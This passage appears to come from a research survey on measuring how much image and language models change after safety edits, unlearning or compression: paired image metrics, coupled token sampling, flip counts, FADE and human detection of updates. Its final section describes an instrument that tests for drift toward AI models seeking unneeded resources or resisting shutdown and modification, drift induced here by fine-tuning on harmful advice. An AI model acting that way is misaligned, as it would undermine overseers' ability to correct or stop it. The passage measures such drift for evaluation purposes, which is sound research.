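Using the original model's pictures as the reference does not solve the problem if the prompts stay the same. Moon and colleagues also calculated this version of FID on COCO captions. Averaged over all concepts, it was 4.48 for both ESD and SLD, a method that steers the sampler away from a concept without changing the weights. But SLD drew related concepts correctly 50.2% of the time and ESD only 26.0%, compared with 59.2% for the original model. FID didn't reflect this difference because the captions didn't cover most of what ESD had damaged.

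### Whether the specialised tests agree

These tests don't agree well enough to be used as the standard for checking LPIPS or FID. *EMMA* and Saha and colleagues both erased objects from the same list of 79, and in both studies the original model drew the right object more than 90% of the time. After erasure with UCE, *EMMA* reports 93.4% for randomly chosen other objects and 86.0% for similar ones, while Saha and colleagues report about 67%. The most likely reason is that *EMMA* uses prompts like "an image of a car", whereas many of Saha and colleagues' prompts are more detailed, like "a small red wooden car". An edited model may fail on the detailed prompt even if it can still draw a car from the simple one.

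For artists, even the ranking of methods differs between studies. *EMMA* and a study by Amara and colleagues both measured how often a model still produced the style of artists similar to the erased one, and the original model scored about 69% in both. In *EMMA*, MACE scored 58.1% and UCE 30.2%. In the study by Amara and colleagues, MACE scored 49.2% and UCE 61.0%. The studies used different artists and settings, and *EMMA* used a classifier trained on 129 styles, while Amara and colleagues used CLIP. Human judgements of the same pictures would be needed to tell which ranking is right.

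Komaei Koma and colleagues found a similar gap between their two benchmarks. ADV's counting score fell by 49.8% on one and 7.8% on the other.

Classifiers are less reliable on edited models' pictures. *EMMA* checked three automatic judges against human labels, using pictures from prompts for four objects. All three were at least 96.5% accurate on the original model's pictures. After three methods had erased the objects, the best judge averaged 67.8%, CLIP 50.7% and the worst 36.8%. Half-erased objects are probably hard to classify, so the error may be smaller on retained concepts. Saha and colleagues reduce the risk of misclassification by using four judges, whose figures for retained concepts differ by only a few points.

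None of these five benchmarks reports LPIPS among its main results, so we have to infer from how LPIPS works what a paired score would have shown. Saha and colleagues generated more than 20,000 pictures per model with identical seeds, so anyone who has the pictures could easily calculate the distances and compare them with the judges' answers for each prompt.

### Separating intended change from drift

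Paired scores can be made more specific by measuring the distance only where nothing should have changed. Suppose an edit erases a celebrity and the prompt asks for that person on a beach. The face should change and the beach should not. Masked LPIPS leaves the person's region out of the average. If D(p) is the LPIPS difference at position p of a layer, and m(p) is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it, then the layer contributes

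Σ m(p) D(p) / Σ m(p)

and the total over all layers is the masked distance.

Suppose the face fills 20% of the picture. One edit causes a distance of 0.5 within the face and 0.05 elsewhere, and another causes 0.1 within the face and 0.15 elsewhere. Ordinary LPIPS gives 0.14 for both:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.14

Masked LPIPS gives 0.05 for the first edit and 0.15 for the second, which barely changed the face and altered the beach.

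The mask has to cover the person in both pictures, because the edited model may put the new person somewhere else. If the whole composition changes, no mask will help much. A changed face also affects LPIPS just outside the mask. A wider mask reduces this effect but hides more of the background. Masking also hides any change to a second person's face, unless the mask covers only the erased person.

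An artistic style covers the whole picture, so researchers have no region to mask. They instead report separate LPIPS averages for the erased artist and for other artists. The difference between the two averages, which *TEA* also reports, is a poor summary of drift. An edit that scores 0.40 on the erased artist and 0.10 on the others has the same difference as one that scores 0.60 and 0.30, but only a third of the drift on other artists.

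Averaging over all other artists can also hide damage to those most similar to the erased one. In *EMMA*, UCE kept 39.7% of pictures recognisable for randomly chosen artists, but only 30.2% for similar artists. Reporting close and distant artists separately would be more informative.

### Direction, meaning, bias and untested prompts

Paired distances don't show whether a change is for the better. When SPARE replaced the tennis player Lleyton Hewitt with a child, the edited model also drew some other athletes as children, while its pictures of the tennis player Jennifer Capriati seemed to improve. SSIM would fall in both cases.

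Scores with a direction have a different weakness, because gains can cancel losses in an average. In the tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, UCE raised the shape score by 15.8% and lowered the score for positions on the page by 21.6%. The average composition score still rose by 1.2%, so the average alone would not reveal the loss.

Neither LPIPS nor FID identifies what has changed in a picture. Replacing an adult athlete with a child may produce the same distance as changing the stadium. The CLIP score is better at this, but it gives little weight to how objects are arranged. After the UCE edit, it fell by only 2.4% on neutral prompts. Tests with specific questions can identify such errors, but only those their designers thought to check. For example, ADV drew single objects as well as the original model (93.1% against 92.5%), and the damage appeared only on prompts for two objects, where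 the success rate fell from 35.1% to 19.9%.

Bias is a property of a set of pictures, so a paired score can miss it even when every picture is measured perfectly. Suppose the original model draws 50 women and 50 men for 100 seeds of "a surgeon", and that changing the person's sex always adds a distance of 0.3. One edit turns 20 women into men and 20 men into women. Another turns 40 women into men. Both have a paired score of 0.12, but the first leaves the balance unchanged and the second leaves 10 women and 90 men. FID calculated against the original's pictures for this prompt alone could detect the difference with enough pictures, but it probably would not if this prompt were pooled with thousands of others.

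*EMMA* tests for bias by comparing pictures within one model. It generates pictures for a neutral prompt, such as "a person walking down a street", and for versions that specify a man or a woman. The gender bias score is

B = average of [ sim(neutral, man) − sim(neutral, woman) ]

where sim is the similarity between two pictures, by CLIP or by SSIM. A positive score means that the model's default person looks more like its men. With CLIP, the score was 0.005 for the original model and 0.014 after ESD had erased objects.

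*EMMA* concludes that ESD increased both gender and ethnic bias, but its CLIP results support only the claim about gender. The ethnic bias score for Black people, measured against White people, fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028 in all five kinds of erasure. These differences are small, and *EMMA* gives no error margins for them. Benitez Pereira and colleagues found that erasure tended to weaken associations between attributes, including stereotyped ones such as the link between men and politics, so an edit may also reduce some biases. For a particular prompt, counting the people of each group in a few hundred pictures would be easier to interpret than a difference between similarity scores.

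No measure covers prompts that nobody tested. Benitez Pereira and colleagues normally used a single prompt, "an image of" followed by the concept's name. When they tried ten prompts on ten scenes, the average results hardly changed, which supports using just one. But after SPARE had replaced the football field with the moon, the moon also appeared in pictures of basketball courts for most prompts, though not for "a crowded basketball court full of people". They would have missed this damage if they had tested only that prompt.

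Measures can also miss damage when the test prompts are too far from the erased concept. ResAlign-s, another method Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, lost only 5.7% of its composition score, and its FID was 18.66, compared with 17.87 for the original model. They then rewrote 200 nudity prompts to be harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". On these prompts, a score based on questions about the picture fell by 41.4%. The edit had barely changed the results for most unrelated prompts but had badly damaged the model's ability to draw ordinary people in the same situations.

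## Pairing the outputs of language models

Two language models can share the random numbers they use to generate text, though they have no starting noise for a seed to fix. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, its network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

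### Sharing the random numbers

A common way to make the draw is the Gumbel-max method. For each token v, the sampler takes a separate random number uᵥ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and chooses

next token = the v with the largest value of log pᵥ + uᵥ

where pᵥ is the token's probability. With this particular distribution, each token comes out on top exactly as often as its probability requires, so the method does not alter what a model tends to write. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, couple two models by giving both the same random numbers at each step. PyTorch, the software library behind many language models, already samples this way by default, so it can be enough to run both models with the same seed.

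Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the edited model 0.7 and 0.3. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", the totals are

| Model | "yes" | "no" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.8 = −0.12 | "no" |
| Edited | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.8 = −0.40 | "yes" |

The two models choose the same token in most draws. The original model chooses "no" when that token's random number exceeds the other token's by more than log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The edited model does so when the gap is more than log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The models therefore differ only when the gap falls between these two values, which happens in 10% of draws.

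If the original and edited models each draw their own random numbers, their outputs differ in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of cases. We can infer almost nothing about the edit from this figure, because two copies of the original model sampled independently differ even more often, in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases. When two identical copies share random numbers, their outputs never differ.

No other way of pairing the draws could bring the rate below 10%. The limit is the total variation between the two sets of probabilities,

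TV = ½ Σ |pᵥ − qᵥ|, summed over all tokens v

with p for the original model and q for the edited one. The transport inequality for pictures gives the same limit if the distance is 0 for equal tokens and 1 for different ones. With more than two tokens, the Gumbel-max method can miss the optimum. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) gives its guaranteed rate of agreement as (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), so for a total variation of 0.1 the models could differ up to 18% of the time. The loss is probably small in practice. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) tested the method on a task in which a small model proposes tokens for a larger one, and it nearly matched the best possible coupling.

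The method also has a useful stability property. If the original model produced "yes" and the edit made "yes" relatively more likely, the edited model will produce "yes" too. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the same probabilities. The property may fail when a model discards unlikely tokens before sampling, as many chatbots do.

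### Where the texts part

A small chance of disagreement at each token adds up over a long text. If every token had a 10% chance of differing, the two texts would agree on their first ten tokens 35% of the time and on their first fifty only 0.5% of the time. At 1% per token, nearly two thirds of pairs would differ within the first hundred tokens. In real texts the chance varies from token to token, because many tokens are almost certain and a few have many plausible alternatives.

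After the first different token, the two models are continuing different texts, so their probabilities would differ even if the edit had no further effect. Suppose the original model writes "a wheat field" and the edited one writes "a golden wheat field". From "wheat" on, each word in the edited text is one place later and is sampled with random numbers that the original model used for a different word, so sharing the numbers does little to bring the texts back together. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator for each position. They can then restart a model in the middle of a text with the right numbers, which they could not do by reusing the original seed.

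Always taking the most probable token avoids random numbers, but it hides some changes and exaggerates others. In the example above, both models would always answer "yes", while an edit that moved the probabilities from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 would change the answer every time. It also doesn't guarantee that an unedited model will give the same output twice. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) traced changed tokens to 16-bit arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the rounding. The two leading tokens can also have exactly equal scores, which happened in 1.16% of steps for the median case in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026). Text comparisons therefore need a rerun of the unedited model as much as picture comparisons do.

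Sometimes the original model's texts were saved without the random seed. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) take a finished text, infer random numbers that would have produced it, and reuse them under a new prompt. They used this method to write improved versions of students' essays, and teachers found the results more similar to the students' own work than essays produced by other methods. The same method should make it possible to infer random numbers from an old transcript and reuse them with an edited model, though nobody seems to have tried this with a safety edit.

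### Fewer samples and different rankings

Using the same random numbers for both models reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how much an edit changes a model's accuracy, for the same reason that shared seeds help with pictures. Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this method, called coupled sampling, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, asking each question ten times with different seeds. To estimate the accuracy gap between two Llama models of different sizes on college computer science to within about 0.034, coupled sampling needed 40% fewer samples than independent sampling. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. A lightly edited model should be similar enough to the original for a reduction near the high end of this range, and the two normally have the same vocabulary, which the method requires.

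Coupling can also change how often each model wins. Suppose readers always prefer "yes" in the earlier example. With independent sampling, the edited model wins 28% of comparisons and loses 18%. With shared random numbers, it wins 10% and never loses. The margin is 10 points in both cases, but coupling removes the wins that each model got by chance.

With three or more models, this can reverse a ranking by average win rate. In one example by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models have to answer two prompts:

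| Model | Chance of preferred answer, prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Independent sampling ranks C first and A last, while coupled sampling ranks A first. The coupled ranking looks more sensible here because it matches the order of the models' average chances of giving the preferred answer (70% for A, 69% for B and 69.5% for C). The rankings differ only because a win rate treats ties like losses. The margins between wins and losses are the same under both methods, so a ranking by margin would not change.

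Corvelo Benz and colleagues saw a milder version of this with six real models, 500 questions from users and GPT-4o as the judge. With independent sampling, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit version shared first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With coupled sampling, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, only the full-precision model ranked first, and the judge declared 24% more ties between the two. A win rate for an edited model is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports ties and how the texts were sampled.

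### Comparing probabilities on the same text

To compare two models beyond the first different token, researchers can make both read the same text and record their probabilities for each next token. The usual summary is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all positions t:

KL = average over t of Σ pₜ(v) log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) ), summed over all tokens v

It is zero when the models give identical probabilities and about 0.023 for the "yes" and "no" example. The calculation involves no sampling, so chance differences between drawn tokens do not affect it.

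A KL value is hard to translate into changed behaviour. Almeida Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with their originals and counted how often the most probable token changed. The alterations included quantization, the removal of weights or whole layers, and random noise. This rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL had no such simple relation to the rate. Among pairs of compressed models from different reports whose rates differed by at least 10%, KL was lower for the model with more changes in 11% of cases, and total variation was lower for that model in 1%.

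KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. Suppose one edit shifts every token's probabilities by 0.1, while another shifts only every fourth token's, by 0.2. The average squares are equal (0.01), so the two edits have about the same KL, but the average total variation is 0.1 for the first and 0.05 for the second. A KL score therefore depends on how evenly an edit spreads its effect over a text, and this evenness differs between prose and arithmetic. Total variation seems the better number to report.

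The ratio of about one may not hold for safety edits. Almeida Felicio's explanation relies on compression raising the leading token's advantage about as often as it lowers it, whereas training a model to refuse pushes it in one direction.

Both measures also miss anything that is not in the chosen text. If the text comes from the original model and the edited model would have refused, the measures register a change at the first word of the answer, then keep comparing the models on an answer that the edited model would not have written. They also treat all tokens alike, so moving probability from "safe" to "harmless" counts as much as moving it from "safe" to "dangerous".

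### Answers that flip

Questions with right answers allow a simpler paired comparison. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, define

flips = (answers that went from right to wrong + answers that went from wrong to right) / all answers

One study compared compressed language models with their originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. So accuracy, like FID, can hide changes in individual outputs.

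Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why gains and losses cancel, even though a question has more wrong answers than right ones. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered an MMLU question correctly, its preferred option led the next one by 0.76 in probability on average. When it was wrong, the lead was only 0.43, so a small disturbance changed wrong answers more often. One kind of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If 5% of those answers change, it loses 30 right answers. If 15% of the 400 wrong answers change and half of those become right, it gains 30. Its accuracy is still 60%, but 6% of its answers have flipped between right and wrong.

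Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, can hide changes in the same way. It depends on the average log probability of the correct tokens, so a rise in one token's log probability cancels an equal fall in another's.

Flip counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 43% to the count on MMLU. There is no good reason to exclude these changes when measuring drift. Flip counts also need a baseline, because restarting the software or changing the batch can cause flips too. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips in excess of those. Most importantly, a flip shows which option a model picked but not what it wrote to justify the choice. An edited medical chatbot could give the same diagnosis but drop the warning that used to come with it.

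### Comparing free text

For longer answers, edit distance is the most literal measure. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. McNichols and colleagues turn it into a similarity,

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

which is 1 for identical texts. They count characters, but words make the arithmetic easier. Take the sentence "The drug is safe for children". If the edited model writes "The drug is not safe for children", one insertion among seven words gives a similarity of 0.86. If it writes "Children can take this medicine without danger", every word has to change and the similarity is 0. The score is high for the reversal and as low as possible for the paraphrase.

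Sentence embeddings deal better with the paraphrase. A network turns each text into a vector, trained so that texts with similar meanings have similar directions, and the distance between texts x and y is

d = 1 − cos( e(x), e(y) )

where e(x) is the vector for x. The paraphrase should now be close to the original sentence. Unfortunately the negated sentence often is too, because it has the same subject and nearly the same words. In an answer of several hundred words, one "not" is likely to move the vector even less.

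A researcher can also use another language model as a judge, giving it the prompt and both answers and asking whether they differ in meaning or which is better. The researcher then repeats the question with the answers in the other order. A good judge should recognise both the reversal and the paraphrase, but judges are weaker on subtle changes. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained models to tell whether a text came from a 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit version of a model. Accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38% when the models were given a single text. When given texts side by side, they identified the 4-bit ones more than 85% of the time but were right on fewer than half of the others. A judge should therefore always be given both models' answers, and if it finds no difference, that is weak evidence that none exists.

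It also helps to ask the judge narrower questions. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) breaks medical explanations into single claims and has a model check how much of the clinical evidence in the original model's explanation is preserved in the compressed model's. In a comparison of two compression methods, human raters and the automatic judge favoured the same method, by 9.5 and 11.9 points respectively. The check doesn't penalise new unsupported claims, so a drift study would have to run it in both directions.

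Judges that only state a preference are less reliable from case to case. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) compared a 4-bit version of a 103-billion-parameter model with the original. On one set of Spanish prompts, people chose the 4-bit answer 47.7% of the time, a language model chose it 41.7% of the time, and a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) chose it 51.0% of the time.

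### Comparing collections of text

MAUVE is the best-known distribution-level score for text. It turns every text in two collections into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into clusters and records what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Call these shares P and Q. For every weight λ between 0 and 1, it forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and plots the point

( exp(−c KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c KL(P‖R)) )

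where c is a fixed constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It equals 1 when the shares are the same and approaches 0 when the collections have no clusters in common.

Like pooled FID, MAUVE would not change if an edited model swapped its answers to two prompts. It is also unaffected by differences within a cluster, and a cluster of medical advice could easily contain both "safe" and "not safe".

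A researcher who only wants to know whether anything has changed can use a statistical test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) does this for models offered through a company's interface, which the company may have compressed or retrained without notice. The user collects samples from the interface and from a reference version, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. With enough samples, such a test can detect very small changes, so a positive result does not show that a change is large.

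Some drift is hard to see in any single pair of outputs but easy to describe once found. *What's the Difference?* (2025) searched for combinations of words that are more common in one model's texts than in another's. After an upgrade from one GPT version to another, 61% of the stories about a character named Dr. Li mentioned a breakfast with oatmeal, compared with none before. In a single pair, the oatmeal would look like chance. Neither a paired score nor MAUVE would describe this change in words, so a search like this is worth running alongside them.

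### FADE

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a measure that uses both models' own texts and needs no embeddings. FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence) checks how likely each model would have been to write what the other wrote. For a prompt c, with r for the reference model and u for the unlearned one,

FADE = E[ log r(x|c) − log u(x|c) ] + E[ log u(y|c) − log r(y|c) ]

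where x is an answer from the reference model, y an answer from the unlearned model, and each average covers 100 sampled answers. This is the KL divergence in both directions, added up over whole answers. Because half of the answers come from the unlearned model, FADE can register a refusal that the reference model would never have written.

Cho and colleagues use a model trained without the forget set as their reference, since this is the ideal result of unlearning. Their baseline is the FADE between two such models trained with different seeds. Training these extra models was practical because their benchmark, TOFU, is a small set of questions about invented authors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU, then used five methods to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the data.

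No method came close to the baseline on the forget set, and two moved further from it as unlearning continued. The models not trained on data about one author's father produced similar guesses when asked about his profession, such as videographer or dermatologist. One unlearned model produced "narratives narratives narratives", and another produced a statement that its understanding did not cover the subject.

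Forgetting had looked more successful on TOFU's own score, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to a fixed set of right and wrong answers. The best possible score is 0. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, one method improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. The score uses paraphrased answers. When Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead, it dropped to −31.05.

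They also applied FADE to images, using the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The exact likelihood of a picture is too expensive to compute, so they estimated the difference from how well each model removes noise from it. These are the results for Van Gogh's style:

| Model | Pictures no longer recognised as Van Gogh | Other styles recognised | FADE on Van Gogh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
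| Before unlearning | 0% | 98% | 108.2 |
| Never trained on the style | 99% | 93% | 1.9 |
| EraseDiff | 98% | 66% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 72% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 94% | 216.9 |
| Scissorhands | 88% | 51% | 149.2 |

Every unlearning method left the model further from the ideal than it was before. Models trained without the style produced a consistent style of their own, whereas models edited with EraseDiff or ESD produced pictures with hardly any style.

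Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose of the edit. A conspicuous gap is a problem if the edit is meant to hide that the model ever saw some data. When the aim is safety, though, developers often want a refusal, and a model that confidently invents a profession for a stranger is worse than one that declines. The table also shows that FADE on the forget set does not measure drift, since Scissorhands has the lowest value of the four methods but did the most damage to other styles.

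To measure drift, one would compute FADE on retain prompts with the original model as the reference. Cho and colleagues mention using it on retain prompts, but their main results concern forgetting. FADE has no upper limit, and a few answers to which one model assigns almost no probability can dominate it. On TOFU, ordinary guesses had a negative log likelihood of 1 to 4 under a model that had not been trained on the author in question, and of more than 1,600 under one unlearned model. FADE also doesn't account for meaning. It is about 9 whether an edit moves 98% of the probability from "safe" to "harmless" or from "safe" to "dangerous".

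### Whether text can have a JND

Text has no set of human similarity judgements as well established as the one behind LPIPS. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who work with language models readily discussed how similar or varied a model's answers were, but they had no common way to measure it. Some cared about tone, others about characters' names or plot, and they judged by looking through anywhere from a handful of outputs to hundreds.

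Psychologists have come closest to a JND for text with change-detection experiments. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), people read a short text twice and tried to spot a word that had changed. They did not always take in a word's full meaning, and how much they took in depended on whether the sentence put the word in focus. In *Change detection*, by contrast, people reading pairs of sentences in their own language noticed almost every changed noun, even when "flower" became "rose". The kind of change also matters. In earlier work described in *On the noisy spatiotopic encoding of word positions during reading* (Pegado and Grainger, 2020), people found it harder to notice that two neighbouring words had swapped places than that other words had replaced them.

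Pegado and Grainger also measure sensitivity in a way that would suit both texts and pictures:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

As in the proposed test of visible drift, h is the share of changed items that people call different, and f is the share of identical items that they call different. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the correction for guessing, d′ allows for a vague feeling that something has changed. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell changed items from identical ones.

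None of these experiments gives a threshold for an edited model, because they change only one or two words. Two language model answers usually differ throughout, even if both come from the same model. Anyone who sees them side by side will notice, so in a same/different test on the wording, people would always answer "different" nearly 100% of the time.

A useful threshold has to be based on a different judgment. Readers could see two answers to one prompt and say whether they lead to the same conclusion or action, which would count the added "not" as a large change and the paraphrase as no change. Alternatively, they could say whether the same model wrote both answers. Half of the pairs would come from the original model with two different seeds, and the other half would mix answers from the original and edited models. The false-alarm rate f would be how often readers attribute a same-model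 pair to different models. An edit would be one JND in size when readers tell the mixed pairs from the others at an agreed rate, such as 75%. The result would depend on how many answers each reader sees, since readers can only notice a habit like the oatmeal breakfast when it recurs.

### Whether readers notice a new model

There seem to be no published blind studies of whether people notice when a chatbot's model changes. The closest study is about face recognition. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches and, after every search but the first, said whether the model was the same as in the previous one. An old model returned 378 results on average and a new one 20, and participants could see the number of results when they compared searches.

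Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Mohanty and colleagues add that they were better at detecting a change (57.0% correct) than at recognising that nothing had changed (38.4%). But participants said "different" in 57.0% of the cases with a change and 61.6% of those without, so they leaned towards that answer and showed no ability to tell the cases apart. The portrait usually changed from one search to the next, which altered the results whether or not the model had changed. Chatbot users are in the same position when they ask a new question every time. Yet participants rated the new model's results as more accurate, so an update can affect people's opinion of a system even when they don't recognise that it has happened.

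VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o* describes an informal preference test for text, which an anonymous developer put online in August 2025 after many users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o. Visitors saw unlabelled answers from both models and picked the one they liked better. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, but the split is not a reliable estimate because these people chose to take part and to post. The test's setup is more informative than its result. The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting, because the formatting made it too easy to see which was which, so some changes of model are evidently noticeable, at least to people who know both.

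Most other evidence comes from people who knew about the change. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) studies Reddit reactions to announced releases, and *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of the Character AI app across versions without following individual users. Neither study can separate what people noticed themselves from what they had heard about the change.

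Users may also be wrong about what has changed, so their complaints are better evidence that a model has changed than of how it changed. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of people protested that newer models lacked its warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran GPT-4o and two newer models through 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and found no change in measured empathy, although other aspects of psychological safety did shift. However, both newer models were small or specialised, and the empathy score may not capture what users meant by warmth.

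A large change can also come with few visible signs. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to several chatbots every day. In late September, Mistral moved users to a new version of its interface, and the most obvious sign was a new name for one option. The chatbot's average score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92, and its comments became almost three times as long. A regular user might well have noticed the longer comments, but only someone who had kept earlier answers to the same questions could have seen that the scores had fallen.

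## Testing whether a language model's dispositions have moved

Like a comparison of pictures, a test for drift in a chatbot's answers needs a baseline from an unchanged model and should show how small a change it could detect. Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) does this in the most detail for text. It measures changes in a model's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. The method comes from Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which tested whether ways of running a model faster make its output worse.

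### The same questions before and after

The instrument has three sets of questions. The self-interest set tests whether the model declines resources or influence that its task does not require. The oversight set tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third set contains plainly harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second language model, the classifier, assigns each reply to a category, and one of the categories counts as aligned. Drift is the difference between two models' shares of aligned replies, in percentage points.

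The self-interest and oversight sets have 30 questions each, and each question has six paraphrases. Replies to paraphrases of the same question are not independent, because a model that asks for more computing power in one wording will probably do so in the others. Kaplan therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, keeping their paraphrases together. In one comparison, this gave three times the variance estimated by treating every reply as independent, which made the error bars about 1.7 times as long.

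To check that the instrument detects real drift, Kaplan induced drift in two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Kaplan trained them on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers to a chosen share of the questions (the dose) and correct answers to the rest. Every dose used the same questions and amount of training, so only the harmful content differed.

Most comparisons use as their reference the model trained only on correct advice, which plays the same role as the harmless fine-tune in a study of image models. This reference is not neutral, because after training on correct advice, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen when Qwen answered without reasoning first.

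### What the test can detect

For the null test, every model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Across 40 models and settings, the difference on self-interest averaged 0.6 points. Individual differences were typically about 3 points, but they went in both directions and mostly cancelled. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

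This null test covers randomness in answering but not in training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained each model on the same harmless data with three different seeds. The share of harmful requests the models complied with differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points, and by up to 26. Kaplan repeated three of the training runs, and the results agreed within their error bars, but three repeats can't rule out an occasional large difference. A null test for a safety edit should include at least one repeat of the edit.

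The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true drift that the test would detect 80% of the time. A standard significance test calls a drift real when the measured value is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were exactly that large, the measurement would fall short about half the time. An 80% chance of detection requires another 0.84 standard errors, so

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 standard errors

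The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the limit takes four times as many questions. These are some of the limits, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 0% harmful against original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
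| Llama, 0% harmful against original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The limits are lowest where the answers vary least. With reasoning, Qwen gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions and Llama to about 63%. The harmful requests have the highest limits because there are only 35 of them and they have no paraphrases.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on many published results. Studies often report misalignment rates below 1%. To tell 0.4% from 0.9% with the same 80% chance of detection, a study needs

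2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,000

independent replies from each model. Betley and colleagues' evaluation has eight questions, so thousands of replies to it are far from independent.

When a test finds no drift, an equivalence bound shows how much drift there could still be. The bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning at the 75% dose, the measured self-interest drift was −1.2 points and the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the drift was −2.2 points and the interval ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so the bound is 8.6 points. Neither test detected drift, but only the Qwen result is good evidence that any drift is small. Even the Qwen bound is somewhat too tight, because Kaplan ran the two models on different servers, and readings of one unchanged model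 differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

Kaplan also estimated that, in six self-interest comparisons, the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the noise and the classifier for 2% to 16%. More questions would therefore improve precision much more than a better classifier would. The instrument gives both models the same questions but not the same random numbers. Sharing random numbers might reduce the noise further, though probably not by much when the models reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

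### Drift that reasoning hides

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and whether it did so greatly changed the results. The table gives drift on self-interest, in points, and the share of answers to new medical questions that a classifier labelled harmful.

| Harmful share of training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
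| Drift, Qwen without reasoning | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | 0 | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
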